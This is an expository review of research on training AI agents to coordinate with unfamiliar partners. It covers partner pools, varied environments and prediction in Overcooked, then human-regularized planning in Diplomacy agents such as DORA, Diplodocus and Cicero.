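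$$I=H(\bar{\pi})-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(\pi_i).$$

This distinguishes the two pairs of cooks in Coordination Ring. The cooks with opposite fixed habits score 0.69 − 0 = 0.69, while the coin-tossers score 0.69 − 0.69 = 0.

Charakorn's team found that rewarding incompatibility produces diverse specialists, but that they overfit to their training partners. The team therefore trained new partners to reproduce the specialists' behaviour without this dependence. In simulated tests, agents trained with the new partners were more robust than agents trained with the specialists. Like mixed-play, this method keeps the distinct habits while making the partners easier to work with.

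### Larger pools and better tests

A larger pool helps only if the extra partners behave in new ways. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods at three pool sizes. Four of them used 12, 24 and 36 partners, while COLE, which adds partners during training, used 25, 50 and 75. Agents generally did better with larger pools, but the improvement was clear only in kitchens with several recipes, which allow more ways to cooperate. Fictitious Co-Play gained nothing when its pool grew from 24 to 36, and neither did COLE from 50 to 75, even though the larger pools also came with more training.

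Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that neither method has an explicit mechanism for making partners different. But Strouse's Fictitious Co-Play agent improved when its pool grew from 24 partners to 48. The pool size at which adding partners stops helping therefore seems to depend on the kitchens and the test partners.

All the pool-size tests used simulated partners. To create them, Wang's team gave each candidate its own preferences, much as Yu's team had, but kept the ordinary reward so that the partners would not ruin the game. Wang's team then chose partners that required different best responses. The team expressed an agent's score with each partner as a fraction of the score achieved by an agent trained specifically for that partner, which prevents easy partners from dominating the average.

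The researchers checked this test against games with 145 people in two kitchens. They ranked five training methods by their results with people and by their results with each kind of simulated partner. The table shows how closely each simulated partner's ranking matched the ranking from games with people, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Simulated test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
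|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval's partners | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Models of human play | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Self-play agents | 0.7 | 0.1 |

In Counter Circuit, tests with self-play agents barely predicted which method would work best with people. Some earlier claims about diversity based on such tests may therefore not hold for human partners.

The games with people also produced no overall winner. In Coordination Ring, the Maximum Entropy agent came first and the agent trained with hidden preferences came third. In Counter Circuit, they swapped places. Fictitious Co-Play came second in both layouts, and self-play came last. Fictitious Co-Play's pool of random seeds and checkpoints was still competitive with pools that researchers had designed to be diverse.

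Results were similar in a simulated football game, where three agents had to score against a defender and a goalkeeper. The test again measured scores as a fraction of the best response's. Self-play reached 0.20. A method without a pool, which trained the agent with a copy of itself that sometimes acted at random, reached 0.66. The five methods with varied pools all reached between 0.75 and 0.81, too close to rank reliably, so having some variety mattered far more in this game than which kind it was.

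### The same problem in competitive games

More varied opponents can also fail to make a competitive agent stronger. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies methods that build a population of strategies and look for a mixture of them that no opponent can exploit. It proves that making the population more diverse by earlier measures does not necessarily make that mixture harder to exploit.

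Rock-paper-scissors shows how this can happen. Suppose players could also choose "leaf" or "feather", which lose to all three usual moves. A pool of rock, leaf and feather has three different moves, but a player limited to it does best by always playing rock, and an opponent who plays paper then wins every round. A pool of only rock and paper is less varied but much safer. If the player chooses rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds, no opponent can gain more than a third of a point per round on average, counting a win as one point and a loss as minus one.

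Yao's team propose measuring diversity by how far a new strategy extends the range of mixtures the population can play. They prove that increasing this measure brings the population closer to an unexploitable mixture, and in their experiments it produced agents harder to exploit than those from earlier methods. The measure corresponds to the minimum coverage set in cooperative games, since both ignore differences that do not change the best way to play.

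### Partners designed from descriptions

PopGen, the 2026 method whose tests exposed Fictitious Co-Play's gaps, uses language models to create partners. One model writes many descriptions of how a cook might behave, such as specialising in carrying onions to the pot, and selects a varied set of good ones. It then writes a program for each partner. A second model checks each program's behaviour against its description and suggests corrections.

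Teiletche and colleagues used these partners in an unusually well-controlled test of variety. They trained agents with one, two, three, four, six or eight distinct partners, adding copies where needed so that every pool had eight members and the amount of training stayed the same. They generated five separate pools for each number of distinct partners.

Average scores with four scripted test cooks rose by 34% when a fourth distinct partner was added to training, then levelled off. The worst results improved earlier. With one or two distinct partners, every agent failed almost completely with at least one test cook. With three or more, the average score with the most difficult cook rose sharply, to as much as 39 points, or about two soups. The levelling off fits the idea of a minimum coverage set, because this kitchen has only a few main jobs and a partner who takes one leaves the others to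 the agent.

Unlike its rivals, the agent also spread its actions almost evenly over adding onions, starting the pot, collecting soup and serving it. It took a dish and served when its partner fetched onions, and fetched onions when its partner took the dish. In the same tests, adding onions made up 68% of the tasks CoMeDi's agent completed.

PopGen's results varied widely between runs. In the main comparison, its average score with the hardest test cook was 31 points, against 11 for CoMeDi, but the standard deviation across its five runs was 45, so some of its agents must have done very badly with at least one cook. The test may also have suited PopGen, because both its training partners and the test cooks followed written rules with a clear role, although the language models never saw the test behaviours.

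How faithfully partners follow their descriptions also matters. The researchers used the same descriptions to train another set of partners with reward functions written by a language model. A model that watched the games judged that the programmed partners followed their descriptions in 66% of cases and the reward-trained partners in 43%. A pool of partners with diverse descriptions may therefore be much less diverse in play. Agents trained with the programmed partners scored higher in all four games tested.

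PopGen's tests used only simulated partners, and Teiletche and colleagues say a human study is still necessary. The same is true of the 2026 work on cognitively constrained partners, which are built from measured limits on human perception and movement. These partners should make mistakes for the same reasons people do, while partners that act randomly or come from early checkpoints may not.

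## Varying the task as well as the partner

Nearly all the agents that trained with pools of cooks played in the kitchen where they had learned. If someone moves the pot, an agent that cooperates well with strangers may no longer be able to make soup. Training in many kitchens is the natural remedy, and it might also prepare the agent for strangers well enough that nobody would need to build a pool of partners. Gessler and colleagues had already recovered most of the performance lost with strangers by varying only the starting situations.

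*J*(π, ρ; *m*) is the expected score of agent π with partner ρ on task *m*. Training can average this score over partners, tasks, both or neither.

| | One task, *m*₀ | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Own copy as partner | *J*(π, π; *m*₀) | *J*(π, π; *m*), averaged over *m* |
| Varied partners | *J*(π, ρ; *m*₀), averaged over ρ | *J*(π, ρ; *m*), averaged over *m* and ρ |

### Up to 10,000 levels in four games

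The Quake III agents had trained on varied maps, but no comparison showed what the maps contributed. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) measured the effects of varied environments and varied partners separately in four grid-based games. In HarvestPatch, six players pick apples, which grow back only if other apples remain in the same patch. The group does best if everyone holds back, but each player gains in the short term by picking greedily. In Traffic Navigation, eight players head for their own goals, gaining a point for each arrival and losing one for each collision. The other two games were Overcooked and a simplified Capture the Flag with two players on each side.

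In the first experiment, the researchers trained agents by self-play on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated levels, then tested them on 100 new ones. Each larger training set contained the smaller ones. The researchers ran each setting ten times (nine in Capture the Flag). The table gives the average reward on new levels.

| Game | 1 level | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
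| HarvestPatch | 96.9 | 101.0 | 110.0 | 109.8 | 112.5 | *F* = 4.8, *p* = 0.0025 |
| Traffic Navigation | 6.3 | 28.4 | 51.4 | 58.5 | 58.9 | *F* = 314.9, *p* < 0.001 |
| Overcooked | 0.4 | 2.8 | 103.0 | 244.6 | 274.0 | *F* = 106.8, *p* < 0.001 |
| Capture the Flag | 3.0 | 45.0 | 128.8 | 147.7 | 150.5 | *F* = 12.8, *p* < 0.001 |

The last column concerns the gap between an agent's reward on its training levels and its reward on new ones. The *F* statistic compares how much this gap varies between settings with how much it varies between runs of the same setting, so a value near 1 means the setting has no visible effect.

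An Overcooked agent trained in one kitchen scored almost nothing in a new one, while an agent trained in 10,000 kitchens scored 274 in new kitchens and 284 in familiar ones. In most of the games, the gap between new and familiar levels had almost closed by 1,000 training levels. The evidence is weakest for HarvestPatch, where agents trained on a single level already did fairly well on new ones. They averaged 152 on the levels they trained on, compared with 115 for agents trained on 10,000 levels, but some of those single levels may have had more apples.

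To measure more fairly how much variety hurts performance on familiar levels, the researchers tested all the agents on a level they had all trained on. In Traffic Navigation, training on more levels made no difference. In Overcooked, pairs did best after training in 100 or 1,000 kitchens and somewhat worse after 10,000. Capture the Flag showed a similar peak. Agents trained on 100 levels had an Elo rating of 1245 on the shared level, and those trained on 10,000 had 1124.

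Agents trained only on the shared level were the weakest players on it, with a rating of 604. By the Elo formula, they would lose about 98% of games to the agents trained on 100 levels. McKee and colleagues note that navigation is hard to learn on a single large level where rewards are rare. Other levels may have offered easier practice.

In HarvestPatch, an agent's reward also depended on how its neighbours had trained. Rewards were highest for agents that had trained on one level and joined a group that had trained on 10,000, and lowest when this was reversed. Training on many levels may have taught agents to hold back, leaving more apples for a greedy newcomer, but the rewards alone don't show who held back.

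### Larger populations

The second experiment kept to one training level and varied the number of agents that learned together: 1, 2, 4 or 8, and also 16 in Capture the Flag. Each population size had five runs, or 20 in Overcooked, and corresponding runs used the same level. The researchers then mixed agents from different populations, so the agents had to play with partners they had not trained with.

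To check whether larger populations were more varied, they introduced a measure called *expected action variation*. It is meant to capture the chance that two randomly chosen members of a population act differently in the same state. The researchers collect a set of states *S* from simulated games, estimate how often each agent takes each action in each state, and average the differences over all pairs of the *N* agents:

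$$\text{EAV}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\;\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\big|\pi_i(a\mid s)-\pi_j(a\mid s)\big|.$$

Suppose three cooks reach a corner of Coordination Ring. One always goes clockwise, one always goes anticlockwise, and the third goes clockwise 70% of the time. The first two differ by 1 in their probability of going clockwise, the first and third by 0.3, and the second and third by 0.7, so the average difference is 0.67. If all three do the same thing in a second state, the average over both states is 0.33.

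For cooks with fixed habits, the measure equals the chance that a random pair acts differently. Like the mutual information that Charakorn's team used, it gives a score of 0 to two cooks who each choose by tossing a coin, even though they act differently half the time.

The table shows the average reward, or the Elo rating for Capture the Flag, with expected action variation in brackets.

| Population size | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag |
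|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191.6 (0) | 56.8 (0) | 199.5 (0) | 751 (0) |
| 2 | 190.5 (0.20) | 55.7 (0.08) | 263.6 (0.15) | 936 (0.19) |
| 4 | 186.7 (0.36) | 57.5 (0.13) | 281.1 (0.36) | 1042 (0.34) |
| 8 | 184.2 (0.49) | 58.8 (0.18) | 302.9 (0.54) | 1123 (0.44) |
| 16 | – | – | – | 1145 (0.48) |

Larger populations were significantly more varied in all four games, even though agents weren't rewarded for being different, but they produced better agents in only two. In Overcooked, the effect of population size on performance was significant (*F* = 5.2, *p* = 0.008), and most of the gain came from adding a second agent. In Capture the Flag, an agent from a population of 16 would beat a self-play agent about 91% of the time. Population size had no detectable effect on performance in HarvestPatch (*F* = 0.06) or Traffic Navigation (*F* = 0.22).

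The amount of variety cannot explain this pattern by itself, because HarvestPatch populations were about as varied as those in Capture the Flag. McKee and colleagues point out that different actions sometimes lead to the same outcome. The idea of a minimum coverage set suggests another explanation: if the best response hardly changes from one partner to another, an agent has little to learn from meeting more of them. Picking apples greedily brings short-term rewards whatever the neighbours do, and steering around other players works in most kinds of traffic. In Overcooked, however, when one cook fetches onions, the other does best by doing something else.

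These tests took place on the training level, so they don't show whether a larger population would also help on new ones.

### One self-play agent in many kitchens

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested whether varying the task alone can prepare an agent to work with partners it has not trained with. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, uses ordinary self-play but randomly generates a new task for each game.

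The researchers began with a small grid on which two agents earn points while they stand on two different green squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both agents. One run may settle on the red agent going up and the blue agent going down, and another on the reverse, so self-play agents from separate runs failed when paired. Fictitious Co-Play agents did better with unfamiliar partners on this layout but failed when the researchers moved the squares.

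The new method moved the squares and starting positions in every training game and never used the fixed layout. Its agents still scored 0.93 with strangers on that layout, close to the 0.955 that an agent with perfect responses would score. In a harder version, a second pair of squares also earned the reward, which raised the number of good conventions from two to four. The score with strangers fell to 0.40, compared with 0.25 for Fictitious Co-Play.

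For Overcooked, the researchers built a generator that takes the walls of a standard kitchen, places the pots, onions, dishes and serving counters at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. They kept the five original kitchens out of training. They compared the method with self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T. E3T is a form of self-play in which the partner sometimes acts at random and the agent learns to predict its partner's actions. Every agent trained for three billion steps.

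The agents trained on generated kitchens outscored all three rivals in cross-play in the five original kitchens, even though the rivals had trained in those kitchens. In 100 other new kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero. After extra training in a single kitchen, the agents trained on generated kitchens did better there but worse elsewhere.

The researchers then recruited 80 people, half to play in the Coordination Ring kitchen and half in Counter Circuit. The new agents, which had never trained in either kitchen, served significantly more soup with people than Fictitious Co-Play did, but less than E3T. But people rated the new agents the most adaptable and least frustrating partners, and collided with them least. Jha and colleagues suggest that giving way to a person can lower the score, especially when that person has a poor strategy.

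A later paper, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reported less favourable results. In its cross-play scores, Cross-Environment Cooperation beat Fictitious Co-Play only in Coordination Ring, by 175 to 166. It was slightly behind in Cramped Room, and well behind in Counter Circuit (52 to 107) and Forced Coordination (81 to 140). It was trained for a hundred times as many steps as Fictitious Co-Play, so too little training does not explain the result. It is therefore unsettled whether varied kitchens or varied partners better prepare an agent to work with strangers in a kitchen it knows.

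### How a changing task can prevent private conventions

An agent trained in one fixed kitchen can learn its job as a list of moves, such as going to the third square from the left and using whatever is there, while its copy learns a matching list. When the kitchen changes, the same moves may lead to a wall, so the agent has to act on where the onions, the pots and its partner are. Agents from other training runs need the same information, which makes it easier for agents from different runs to work together.

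Movement patterns in Counter Circuit fit this account. One self-play agent always circled clockwise and another anticlockwise, and they struggled to work together. An agent trained on generated kitchens moved around the whole room, spent the most time near the pots, ingredients and serving counter, and could cooperate with both self-play agents.

Random layouts may also break ties. If two green squares are equally far from both agents, nothing favours one assignment over the other. When the positions are random, one assignment is usually quicker, so agents from separate runs have the same reason to choose it. Bullard's speakers similarly shared a reason to give the easiest messages to the most common meanings. But tie-breaking can't explain the high score on the fixed layout, where the tie remained. Those agents must have either responded to each other's moves or happened to learn the same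 rule.

Varying the task removes habits that depend on its details, but not conventions that work in every version of it. Two agents trained separately, each in a thousand different corridors, could still collide if one learned to keep left and the other to keep right.

### Why the first combination failed

Jha and colleagues also varied partners and kitchens together, by training E3T agents on the generated kitchens with partners whose policy was half random. These agents had an average cross-play score of 28 in the five original kitchens, compared with 131 for agents trained with varied kitchens alone. During training, they earned about half as much reward in the same time. The researchers concluded that random partners made learning noisier and that, with the kitchens changing too, the agents probably needed larger networks and longer training. Random moves are also a poor kind of variety,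 because an agent can't learn to predict them.

A different combination had already worked on a smaller scale. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent in 6,000 generated kitchens, with frozen past versions of itself as partners. For each past version, the system recorded the kitchens in which the pair had scored worst and used them more often. The resulting agent outscored three others in all five new test kitchens when paired with a model of human play. In tests with 20 people, it came first in every kitchen except the hardest.

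One competing method also varied both kitchens and partners, but chose them by *regret*, the estimated shortfall from the best possible score. In cross-play between agents, it did worse than self-play on randomly chosen kitchens. Varying both was therefore not enough without a good way to choose the combinations. You et al. acknowledge that an agent's own past versions vary little in strategy, and that the lowest-scoring combinations may be too hard to learn from.

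The quality of the generated tasks also matters. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (2024) reports that only one of the training methods it tested achieved even partial success in new kitchens, and attributes the poor results to generators that produced too little variety and structure.

### Cross-Environment Co-Play

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches using partners with settled habits. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, is Fictitious Co-Play with a different kitchen in every game. First, several agents train separately by self-play on generated kitchens, and the researchers save a copy of each one early, midway and late in training. The copies of six of these agents form a pool of 18 frozen partners. A new agent then trains with a random partner from the pool in a random kitchen.

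The new agent also learns to predict what will happen next. A network with memory condenses everything the agent has observed so far into a list of numbers, *z*. From *z* and the agent's own action *a*, a second network predicts the next state *s*, and training penalises predictions that give a low probability to what actually happens:

$$\max\;\;\mathbb{E}_{m,\rho}\big[J(\pi,\rho;m)\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(s_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big].$$

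The setting λ controls how much prediction counts. Suppose a pot holds two onions and the partner stands beside it with a third. Whether the pot is full a moment later depends on the rules of the kitchen and on what this partner tends to do, so *z* must contain information about both for the agent to predict well. Prediction also gives the agent something to learn from at every step, even when no soup is delivered.

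The researchers first used the foraging game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. When tested with new partners and new goal locations, agents trained by self-play on varied locations earned about half as much as the Co-Play agents. Zhang and colleagues conclude that varying the task did not stop conventions from forming in this game. A convention such as "go to the upper goal" would work almost wherever the goals are.

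In Overcooked, the Co-Play agents had the best average cross-play score in the five original kitchens, even though they had never trained there and most of the other agents had. In 100 generated kitchens, they also beat agents trained on varied kitchens alone, while agents trained in a single kitchen failed.

The researchers then recruited 73 people and assigned each to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Everyone played one game with each of six kinds of agent, in random order. The six were Co-Play, Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy, CoMeDi, Cross-Environment Cooperation and PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner. The Co-Play agents scored significantly higher than all the others. People also found them more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way.

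The study left out E3T, which had scored higher with people than Cross-Environment Cooperation in the 2025 experiment. Each agent trained for three billion steps, so one Co-Play agent and its six partners together used seven times as many steps as a single self-play agent.

### What prediction contributed

When Zhang's team removed only the prediction objective, cross-play scores were clearly lower throughout training, which is good evidence that prediction helped. But both versions had varied partners, so the test does not show how much those partners would help without prediction, or whether prediction would also improve self-play on varied kitchens. The frozen partners may also explain part of the success, since they were far more consistent than the half-random ones in the earlier attempt.

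Prediction might help the agent represent how experienced its partner is. A simple classifier could tell from the agent's internal numbers, *z*, whether a partner came from early, midway or late in training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The same test did not show this for an agent trained by self-play in varied kitchens. When the partners were people, the classifier's estimates loosely matched how much Overcooked experience they reported.

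The agent also acted on the difference. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it held an onion near a pot that contained one onion, while a pot further up contained two. With a well-trained partner, it usually used the nearer pot, apparently expecting the partner to help fill the pots. With a poorly trained partner, it more often went to the other pot and completed a soup itself. In all five kitchens, its choices depended on the partner's stage of training more than chance would explain. However, *z* seems to reflect a partner's general skill better than its specific intentions.

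Unusually varied partners do not explain the method's lead. The researchers measured how varied each pool was, using the same mutual information formula as Charakorn's team. Across the five original kitchens, the Co-Play pool had the lowest average score, 0.30, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play, 0.34 for Maximum Entropy and 0.43 for CoMeDi.

### Changing the task to create partners

Kang and colleagues object that a designer can't always alter the environment, so their method changes only the partners' task. A partner loses points for getting close to randomly selected states, so it has to find another way to do the job. The system gradually stops selecting states the partner needs to reach, such as those involved in picking up a dish. The main agent trains on the normal task, sometimes with these partners and sometimes with a copy of itself.

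In one test, four agents had to reach four different goals, which they could divide among themselves in 24 ways. The new agents scored 982 with their own copies and 957 with strangers, while Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 987 and 236 respectively. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, removing the specially trained partners cut the cross-play score from 168 to 38, whereas removing a component that predicted the partner's actions cut it only to 142. Varied partners mattered much more than prediction in this method, though the agents had only one kitchen to learn.

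Another approach generates partners while the agent is learning. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) creates them by mixing the agent's current policy with biased random behaviour. It favours partners whose results vary most, since these are neither too easy nor too hard. The system can choose kitchens in the same way. According to the 2026 version of the paper, the method outperformed both methods that use partner pools and methods that don't in three sets of cooperative tasks. Its partners are partly random, like those in the combination that failed, but the system selects those the agent can still learn from.

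## Diplomacy: varied partners kept close to human play

Agents can learn to cook with people by training with partners that never saw a human play, partly because a small kitchen allows few ways to share the work. The board game Diplomacy allows far more ways to play, and people use only some of them. Researchers at Meta first trained a Diplomacy agent without human data, and it did poorly among players who followed human habits. They had much more success when they used varied simulated players that stayed close to a model of human play.

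### Seven players who need one another

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for a map of Europe with 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a *supply centre*. A player who controls 18 centres wins. Each turn, the players secretly write an order for each of their units, then reveal all the orders at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, help carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. An attack on a defended province needs support to succeed, so players need allies even though only one can win.

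If nobody wins outright, a common scoring rule uses the square of each player's number of centres, *C*:

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%.

In the *no-press* version, players cannot talk, so they can signal their intentions only through orders. Suppose two allies both border an enemy province. The first can attack with the second's support, or the second can attack with the first's. Both plans work equally well, but if both allies attack, they block each other, and if both give support, nobody attacks. This is the corridor problem, but it comes up repeatedly and with several possible allies. A player may also have more than 10²⁰ combinations of orders to choose from in a turn.

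### Self-play with two players and with seven

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. On each turn, one neural network proposes promising orders for every player and another estimates the value of the resulting positions. DORA then looks for an approximate equilibrium, a set of policies in which each player's policy is a best response to the others. It also tries small changes to the proposed orders, to find better ones that the network did not propose.

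The researchers first tested DORA on a popular two-player version, France against Austria. Five leading players, including the top-ranked one, could practise against it as much as they liked before the official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% in its 13 games as France, which is the harder side. Its overall average was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck.

Theory favours self-play in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium policy π* in such a game guarantees a fixed score *v* on average, whoever the opponent is:

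$$J(\pi^*,\rho)\ge v\quad\text{for every opponent }\rho.$$

If the opponent departs from its own equilibrium policy, the agent's average score cannot fall below *v*, so the agent doesn't need to know which equilibrium its opponent has learned. But an exact equilibrium is hard to find in a large game, and an opponent trained specifically against the two-player DORA won about 90% of games.

With seven players, the guarantee no longer holds. The scores still add up to a fixed total, but two players can both gain at a third's expense. An agent that expects support from a neighbour can lose its position if the neighbour supports someone else. Self-play still produced superhuman agents for six-player poker, which offers few opportunities to cooperate, so the number of players can't be the whole explanation.

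The researchers tested seven-player DORA by placing one copy of an agent among six copies of another. DipNet imitates human players, and SearchBot adds a one-turn search to networks trained on human games. A fourth agent started with such networks and then improved by self-play. The table shows the single agent's average score.

| Single agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs |
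|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |
| Human start, then self-play | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

DORA scored more than an equal share among DipNets, but SearchBot scored twice as much against them. DORA scored less than an equal share among SearchBots, but a single SearchBot did far worse among DORAs. This suggests that DORA had learned a way of playing that worked well among its own copies, rather than simply being a weak player. That way of playing failed even with a second DORA trained from a different random seed. When each run played alone among six copies of the other, the two scored 7.5% and 3.2%.

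Starting from human games helped, but the benefit shrank as self-play continued. The fourth agent's score among SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. In that agent's training games, the original network, trained on human games, always proposed the orders. When the researchers also updated the proposals through self-play, the score after 300,000 updates was 18.6%.

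In Go, moving away from human habits was an advantage. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints an account of AlphaGo Zero by David Silver, one of the researchers behind it. During self-play, the Go program rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, then replaced some of them with its own. Professionals now study the new sequences. A stronger move in Go works even if the opponent has never seen it, but an unfamiliar offer of support in Diplomacy may achieve nothing.

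### A range of partners around human play

The next agent, Diplodocus, used a model of human play throughout its training. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained a network on about 46,000 online games to imitate the better half of the players. The network gives each action *a* a probability τ(*a*). Each simulated player then looks for a policy π that scores well without moving too far from τ:

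$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)\;-\;\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau).$$

*Q*(*a*) is the expected score after action *a*, and *D*_KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The setting λ controls how much that difference costs. The solution multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that grows with its value:

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\tau(a)\,\exp\!\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big).$$

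Suppose people choose a familiar move worth 0 80% of the time and a better move worth 1 the other 20%. The familiar move has a weight of 0.8 whatever λ is.

| λ | Weight of the better move | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 × e^0.1 = 0.22 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.2 × e^1 = 0.54 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 × e^5 = 29.7 | 97% |

A player with a large λ therefore behaves much like a person, and one with a small λ nearly always takes the better move. The simulated player will choose a move that people almost never make only if the move has a large advantage or λ is very small.

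The value of an action depends on what the other six players do, so the program adjusts all seven policies over many rounds. In each round, it draws a random λ for every player. When Diplodocus plays, the possible values after the first turn are 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. These are small because a good order may add only a few hundredths to the expected score. An advantage of 0.05 in expected score multiplies an order's weight by 1.6 if λ is 0.1, and by 148 if λ is 0.01.

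The range of λ serves as a pool of partners that don't have to be trained separately. They differ in how strongly they pursue the best move, but all start from human habits. The pool in Fictitious Co-Play also contained partners of different skill, but their conventions came from random seeds. The self-play games also draw λ at random, so Diplodocus learns about the positions careless players reach as well as those strong players reach.

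For its own moves, Diplodocus sets λ to 0.01 on the first turn, which makes its openings more varied and more human-like, and to 0.0001 after that. It models other players as varying in how human-like they are, but with the lower λ its own moves are close to the best response.

### Two hundred games with people

The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus trained with different values of λ, along with a retrained DORA and an agent called BRBot. BRBot had learned a best response to the imitation network alone, much as Carroll and colleagues had trained a cooking agent with a single model of human play.

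Sixty-two people, from beginners to experts, played 200 games. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew one player was an agent, but not which one. Each agent played 50 games. The ranks in the table come from Elo ratings of the 43 people and agents who played at least five games.

| Agent | Simulated players in training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 27% | 1 |
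| Diplodocus-Low | λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Human imitation only | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Its own copies, no human data | 13% | 32 |

DORA, trained by a method whose agent had beaten top players in the two-player game, scored slightly less than an equal share. The scores have standard errors of three or four percentage points, so the gap between DORA and Diplodocus is clear, but the gap between BRBot and Diplodocus could be due to chance. Bakhtin and colleagues also say the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

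Games among artificial players separated the agents more clearly. Against a mixed population, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, and BRBot scored 18%. An agent that started from human games but then trained by self-play, with no penalty for departing from how humans play, scored 15%, so human data helped much more when it continued to guide training. But five of the eight agents in the test population planned the same way as Diplodocus, which may have favoured it.

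The evidence for drawing λ from a range is weaker than the evidence for staying close to human play. The researchers write that a range worked better in practice than one fixed value, but neither the tournament nor the population test scored a version of Diplodocus with a fixed λ. They suggest that BRBot did worse because it had overfitted to the imitation network, which makes serious mistakes more often than people do.

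Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, though they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "very weak", while the other two rated it very highly. The experts noticed that DORA attacked too many neighbours at once and misjudged how people would respond. One said that BRBot offered support to almost everyone, so the other players could not tell whom it really wanted as an ally.

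### Cicero and negotiation

In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn, and nothing binds them to their promises. Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), combined the planning method behind Diplodocus with a language model. It played 40 games in an online league against people who did not know during play that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

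Human data shaped nearly every part of Cicero. The researchers had records of 125,261 online games. About 40,000 of these included conversations, with 12.9 million messages in total. The researchers took a language model already trained on internet text and trained it further on these messages to learn how players negotiate. They trained another model to predict people's orders from the board and the conversation. Cicero used those predictions as τ in its planning, so a promise of support made the promised order more likely.

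Cicero's planner weighed what people usually do after a given conversation against what the other player would gain by doing something else. It did not separately judge whether a message was a lie. In one example, Cicero played France and proposed to England that they stop fighting. When England agreed, Cicero predicted a retreat and withdrew its own fleet. When England refused, Cicero prepared for an attack. When England agreed but asked Cicero to leave two provinces undefended, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies in place.

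To write a message, Cicero first chose its own planned orders and target orders for the recipient, then generated text to match. Filters removed many messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much. The league results therefore measure the whole system and cannot separate the effects of the language, the planning and the varied values of λ.

### Language models as Diplomacy players

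More recent agents use general language models. *DipLLM* (2025) splits the choice of a turn's orders into a series of smaller decisions and trains a language model to move towards an equilibrium policy. Training without splitting the choice brought little improvement. One test places the agent among six DipNets. This is a weak guide to play with people, because DORA scored well above an equal share in the same setting and then did poorly in the human tournament.

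*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game. After each round of negotiation, the model summarises what the players agreed, states whether it intends to keep its promises, and labels each relationship on a scale from enemy to ally. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains language models through reinforcement learning on full games with negotiation. The reward for each game depends on how its result compares with the results of other games played from the same conditions. These models start with a great deal of human language, but they could still drift from human habits, as earlier agents that started with human moves gradually did through self-play. The study also develops tools for identifying which behaviours change during training, which could help detect such drift.

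Researchers can also compare human and LLM conversations directly. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to label tactics in messages, such as reassurance, and examines how those tactics relate to success in the game.

### Can variety replace knowledge of people?

In Overcooked, training with varied partners partly replaced the need for data on human play. Fictitious Co-Play worked better with people than an agent trained with one rough model of them, and later researchers added partners with human-like biases without recording how people played. Diplomacy is harder because it has so many conventions. Suppose that 20 common situations each have two equally good arrangements, which gives about a million possible combinations. A pool of 32 partners from separate self-play runs would almost certainly include both arrangements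 for each situation, but would be very unlikely to include the combination that people use.

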